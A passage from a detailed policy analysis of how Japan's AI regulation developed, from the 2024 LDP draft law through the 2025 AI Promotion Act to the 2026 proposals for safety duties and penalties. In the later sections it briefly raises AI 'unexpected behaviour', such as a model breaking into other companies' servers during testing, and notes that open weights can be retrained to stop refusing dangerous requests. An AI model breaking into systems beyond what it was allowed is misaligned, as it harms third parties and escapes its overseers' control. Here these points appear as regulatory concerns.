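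The association also asked the volunteers to drop the proposed legal duties on external testing and outside searches for vulnerabilities. It said that independent teams within a company could do the testing, and that there were not yet good standards for choosing or judging auditors. Those standards were indeed lacking, but at least five of the association's members (Adobe, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce) had already promised external testing when they signed the American commitments. The association may have read the vulnerability duty as a form of audit because the draft was loosely worded. The American text is about encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and the volunteers included the word "promote" on one slide but left it out on two others.

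The law would probably have placed little burden on Japanese companies at first, since few of them were training models as large as those of the leading American developers. Enforcement abroad was a more serious problem. Developers with offices and customers in Japan would have had good reason to comply, but the unknown company in scenario A might have ignored the law, in which case the burden would have fallen mostly on the developers that were already the most cooperative. Designation could still have been useful if the government had publicly named a developer that refused to answer, because Japanese banks and ministries could then have avoided its model.

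### What the 2024 white paper kept

The project team took up the draft in its second AI White Paper, also dated 11 April 2024, so BSA's written comments came too late to influence the White Paper. But the team had heard from the AI Governance Association, an industry group, five days after the volunteers' presentation.

In the white paper's chapter on safety, the LDP's project team made voluntary action under guidelines the basis of Japan's approach. But the team also wrote that society couldn't always accept AI as a black box, and that models that might endanger the public needed some legal duties on safety and transparency. It therefore recommended that the government draw on the volunteers' ideas to create a "minimum necessary" legal framework for extremely high-risk models, and it attached the volunteers' outline as an annex.

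In the 2023 white paper, the team had only wanted the government to study possible measures, including legal ones. It now recommended a statute and had a fairly detailed example of what it might contain. The team also told the government to consider whether existing laws on medicine, finance and self-driving cars needed changes, and asked AISI to study third-party audits, which BSA wanted to keep out of the law.

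The volunteers' draft would have selected developers by the scale and purpose of their models, but the team recommended a law for models that pose "extremely high risk." That test is closer to what people worry about, but officials can establish scale and purpose fairly early, whereas somebody has to test a model before they can judge its risk. Under the draft, the duty to test would begin only after designation. The team left this problem to the government, which was to clarify the law's scope and duties in light of developments abroad and the Hiroshima AI Process. The recommendation doesn't mention penalties, although the annex does. In the same chapter, the team asked for a plan against disinformation by that summer but set no deadline for the law on frontier models.

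## How the draft's ideas fared in the 2025 AI law and its 2026 revision

In May 2024, a month after the party's second white paper, the AI Strategy Team of government officials produced *「AI制度に関する考え方」について*, which discussed when hard law should replace guidelines. Its specific proposals began with developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, roughly the companies the volunteers wanted to regulate. It also covered four subjects outside the volunteers' narrower proposal: companies that supply or use high-risk AI, AI that criminals are likely to misuse, disinformation, and intellectual property.

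That summer the government set up a study group on AI rules under the AI Strategy Council, with Matsuo as chair and the head of AISI as deputy chair. Ikegai and Tonomura, who had helped write the draft law, were among the fourteen members listed by the Cabinet Office. Okada, who had also helped write it, took part as a member of the council. He and Matsuo were the only council members present when the group heard from Google and others on 12 September 2024, according to 内閣府's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). So three of the draft's five authors were advising the government while it prepared a law without their main proposal. The study group also had a member from a national association of consumer advisers, while the project team's guest lists included no organisation of that kind.

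### Why the government left out binding duties

The council adopted the study group's draft report on 26 December 2024. Jiji Press reported that Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida as prime minister, told ministers to send a bill to the Diet soon. According to the same story, the report limited legal regulation to matters where the government couldn't expect companies to act voluntarily, because excessive rules might hold back innovation.

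By that test, the volunteers' seven duties looked unnecessary, since the leading American developers had already promised much the same. The study group also thought existing laws could handle AI in essential services. Its official summary, by AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, noted complaints that Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using AI, and new duties for developers would do little to change that.

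The test makes sense for ordinary risks but works badly for rare, severe ones. A government often learns that a company won't cooperate only when the company refuses a request, which may happen in the middle of an emergency. The test also doesn't deal with the volunteers' scenario B, in which a cooperative American company answers its own regulators first. The study group saw part of this problem and wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information, but without a penalty for those that refused.

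The council had adopted the report some weeks before Donald Trump repealed the American executive order in January 2025, so the repeal can't explain the choice. The election result may have mattered, but the preference for voluntary action long predated it.

The government received 4,557 comments on the report between 27 December and 23 January, according to the council's secretariat. Of these, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, including groups for newspapers, recorded music and animation, which the project team hadn't heard from. The comments had little chance to change the bill's structure, because officials had probably settled the main points well before the interim report was finished. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office was already explaining a draft, article by article, to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks bills before they go to the cabinet.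 The council and study group completed the interim report on 4 February in a half-hour joint meeting, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

The report did leave an opening. Once the government had taken the recommended steps, it was to go on studying rules for future risks.

### What the AI Promotion Act contains

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and required an AI Basic Plan. This gave a legal basis to the central body and national strategy that the party had called for in 2023. Other provisions cover research, shared facilities, training and guidelines based on international norms. The Cabinet Office's summary of the law described its goal as making Japan the easiest country in which to develop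 and use AI.

Under Article 16, the state's main tool for dealing with risk, the government collects information on AI trends and analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights or interests. It can then give businesses guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Under Article 7, businesses that use AI in their work must cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026). A supplementary article requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international and social changes, and to take further measures if needed.

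Although the Act is a statute, it works much like a guideline for an unwilling company. If officials ask a foreign developer whether its new model can help people write malicious software, the developer ought to answer. If it doesn't, officials can only ask again or offer advice, because they can't order it to reply or fine it.

The Act kept the parts of the volunteers' draft that gave tasks to the government, such as training specialists and supporting research. It left out the designation of developers, the seven duties, the regular reports and the inspections.

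### The party moves from regulation to "trust"

In December 2025, the party's subcommittee on AI and web3 returned to the idea of outside testing. The Liberal Democratic Party's urgent proposal on AISI called for the institute to become a body that developers around the world would commission to evaluate frontier models before release, and for Japan to sign cooperation agreements with the main developers. The volunteers had proposed a legal duty to arrange outside testing. The party now hoped to make AISI good enough that companies would choose to use it, but they would be free to decline.

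In May 2026 the subcommittee published 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). Its main goal is an "AI-driven state", in which Japan redesigns government, industry and daily life on the assumption that AI is available. A slide version, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), attributes the new ambition to the arrival of AI agents, which carry out tasks, whereas earlier chatbots only answered questions. The full paper sets out three "paradigm shifts" for policy, including a move from arguing over how strict regulation should be to the "design of trust".

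Almost anyone could support that phrase, because a trustworthy system might depend on fines, voluntary tests or both. A ministry couldn't tell from the phrase alone whether to draft a penalty. In 2024 the party had at least asked for a legal framework, however small.

Still, the idea soon reappeared in government. On 28 October 2026 Shiozaki, now a State Minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting of the group reviewing the AI Promotion Act and told members that a "flat" debate about strengthening or loosening regulation was no longer enough. The remark is very close to the white paper's heading, and Shiozaki had helped run the party's project team. It is better evidence of a link than most of the matching text from 2023, although it concerns how to frame the debate, not what to put in the law.

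### The proposals of October and November 2026

The government had been considering penalties before the review group met. On 22 October, according to the Korean news site inews24, the Yomiuri newspaper reported that the government might fine companies that neglected to prevent cyberattacks or ignored investigations and orders. A new council on AI and digital reform first met that day, with the AI law on its list of issues.

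The review group has seven members, and this time none of them represents consumers. Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. Three members, Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, worked on the 2024 draft law. The others are Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo; Yosuke Okada, the head of the AI company ABEJA; and Miho Naganuma of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

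At the first meeting, members thought Article 16 worked in some respects but not in others. One suggested that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only threatened, since the article refers to infringements that have already happened. Members also pointed out that industry-specific laws apply near the point of use and don't cover the development and testing of models. Others warned against using the AI law to deal with every risk, and against rules so unclear that companies couldn't tell whether they were covered. The minutes don't name the speakers, so we can't tell what the three people who wrote the draft argued.

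On 11 November officials presented a first proposal. They divided AI systems by capability and risks by type, which gave four combinations. They saw a strong need for binding law only for specified risks from AI above a certain level of capability. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three combinations. Companies that provide highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report to the government, which could recommend improvements and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties.

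The group also heard from six companies that day: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts "insufficient" and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, according to 日本時事新聞. That is a change from 2024, when BSA opposed much of the volunteers' draft. But Anthropic also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, which would keep its costs down. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a service is released, and to limit incident reports to cases such as actual serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, wanted protection for trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign services.

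The group's outline followed on 18 November. It covers the use of AI in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that causes serious disruption. It lists five matters for the law: safety duties, reporting, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for AISI. Officials could collect information when serious harm had occurred or was likely, which goes further than Article 16 and than Google wanted.

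The outline's penalties are milder than those the Yomiuri reported in October. A company that neglected its safety measures would be punishable only if it then ignored a demand from the government. The group called these penalties "indirect". They suit a duty written in general terms, because the government can specify in an order exactly what the company must fix before it is punished. But a careless company can wait for the government to notice, then comply and avoid punishment. The volunteers had been inconsistent on this point, and the review group chose the narrower of their two versions.

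The outline also records a reason for going beyond the 2025 Act, which is that some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16. The outline doesn't identify the companies or the investigations, so it is hard to judge how serious the refusals were. But the interim report of 2025 had reserved binding rules for cases where voluntary action couldn't be expected, and the refusals gave the government examples of such cases.

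The government presented the outline of a bill on 27 November and plans to complete it early and submit it to the Diet, according to Jiji Press in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). A longer version of the story in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), confirms that recommendations would come first, followed by orders and then punishment. The safety duties had also become more specific. According to a Kyodo report relayed by Sina, providers would have to make their AI refuse requests for cyberattack methods or help with biological weapons, and prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. People who merely use AI would face no penalties.

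The amounts are less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison for individuals, along with inspections and the public naming of companies. The Jiji and Kyodo reports give no figures. Faisal's are at least plausible, because a 2020 amendment to Japan's privacy law set the same two maximums for disobeying an order. For Halden, the invented company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be less than 0.01% of a year's sales. Halden would probably worry more about a public order or losing Japanese customers.

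### Choosing the models to cover

The volunteers left the size threshold open in 2024, and the review group still hasn't set one. Officials showed the group two foreign thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations or more. Laws in California and other American states set the threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher.

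Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and know early whether the law will apply. But it is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods let a developer produce the same model with a fifth of the compute, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 2 × 10²⁵ and drop below the American threshold, while remaining just as useful to a criminal. One member of the review group expected the necessary compute to fall and wanted to measure capabilities as well.

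The November outline leans towards using capability to decide which AI is covered. It would cover AI that could play a central role in causing serious harm, and might exempt services built for a narrow, low-risk purpose. As with the party's "extremely high risk" test of 2024, someone would first have to examine the models, and AISI was still poorly equipped for that in early 2026. Japan could use compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which duties apply, though this approach would still miss an unusually dangerous small model.

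The outline adds a second condition, that people in Japan use the service to "a certain extent". This helps companies tell whether they are covered, and spares foreign firms with hardly any Japanese customers. It works much less well as a measure of risk, because a gang abroad could attack a Japanese hospital using a model that nobody in Japan has ever paid for.

### Open weights and companies abroad

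Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are harder to fit into the proposal. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or cut off a customer. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and no order can recall the copies. Members of the review group also raised the problem of open models whose developer is unknown. Google wanted the same safety standards for every company, whether or not it published its weights.

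The volunteers wanted to regulate developers, but the review group's outline is aimed at companies that provide AI as a service. A Japanese cloud company that offers someone else's open model to the public might count as the provider, while a developer that only posts the weights online might not. The outline advises caution about imposing safety duties on businesses that build on a model whose provider already meets them, so the small Osaka company using Halden's model for invoices would probably still avoid most of the burden.

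A focus on services may also leave out models that a developer uses only internally. That would be a significant gap in a law partly about loss of control, since a model could break into another company's computers during testing, before the developer offers it to customers.

The outline clearly intends the law to apply to foreign services that enough people in Japan use, but it is less clear about how to enforce it. Its list of five matters for the law to cover doesn't include a duty to appoint a local representative, which the EU's law imposes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have businesses in Japan and reasons to obey, but the company in the volunteers' scenario A could still ignore an order. SB Intuitions and some members of the group feared that domestic companies would then carry most of the burden.

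### An old design and a new reason

The 2026 proposal seems to continue the work of the 2024 draft. Three of the five people who wrote the draft sit on the review group, and two of them, Ikegai and Okada, had joined the government's expert panel in September 2025, after the Act passed. Both schemes single out a small number of powerful models and give AISI a role. If Faisal is right that the government would designate providers by their users and capabilities, the two schemes are even more alike.

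But the same three people were advising the government in 2024 and early 2025, when it left binding duties out, so their presence can't explain why it changed its mind. The outline cites growing concern since 2026 about AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour. At an international meeting on AI security on 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi promised a review of the law.

Some of the shared design is also common in Japanese law. The privacy law, for example, already moves from recommendations to orders to penalties, so officials could have come up with this part of the plan without reading the volunteers' slides. The volunteers' most distinctive idea, that industry should write the detailed standards, isn't among the outline's five items.

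New dangers and uncooperative companies probably explain the timing. The 2024 draft may have influenced the details, but showing that would require a record of who proposed what.

| | 2024 draft law | AI Promotion Act (2025) | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of foundation models above an undecided scale | Businesses in general, as well as public bodies, researchers and citizens | Providers of highly capable AI services with enough use in Japan, including foreign ones |
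| Duties | Seven internal arrangements, such as outside testing and protection of weights | Cooperate with government policy | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, and dangerous unexpected behaviour |
| Reporting | Regular compliance reports, with more on demand after a breach or incident | No enforceable duty | Serious incidents, and information on demand |
| State powers | Designate developers, review reports, request corrections, inspect | Investigate, guide and advise | Demand reports, recommend, order; also inspect, according to Faisal |
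| Penalties | Surcharges or criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None | For breaking reporting duties or orders; Faisal reports fines of up to 100 million yen and up to a year in prison |
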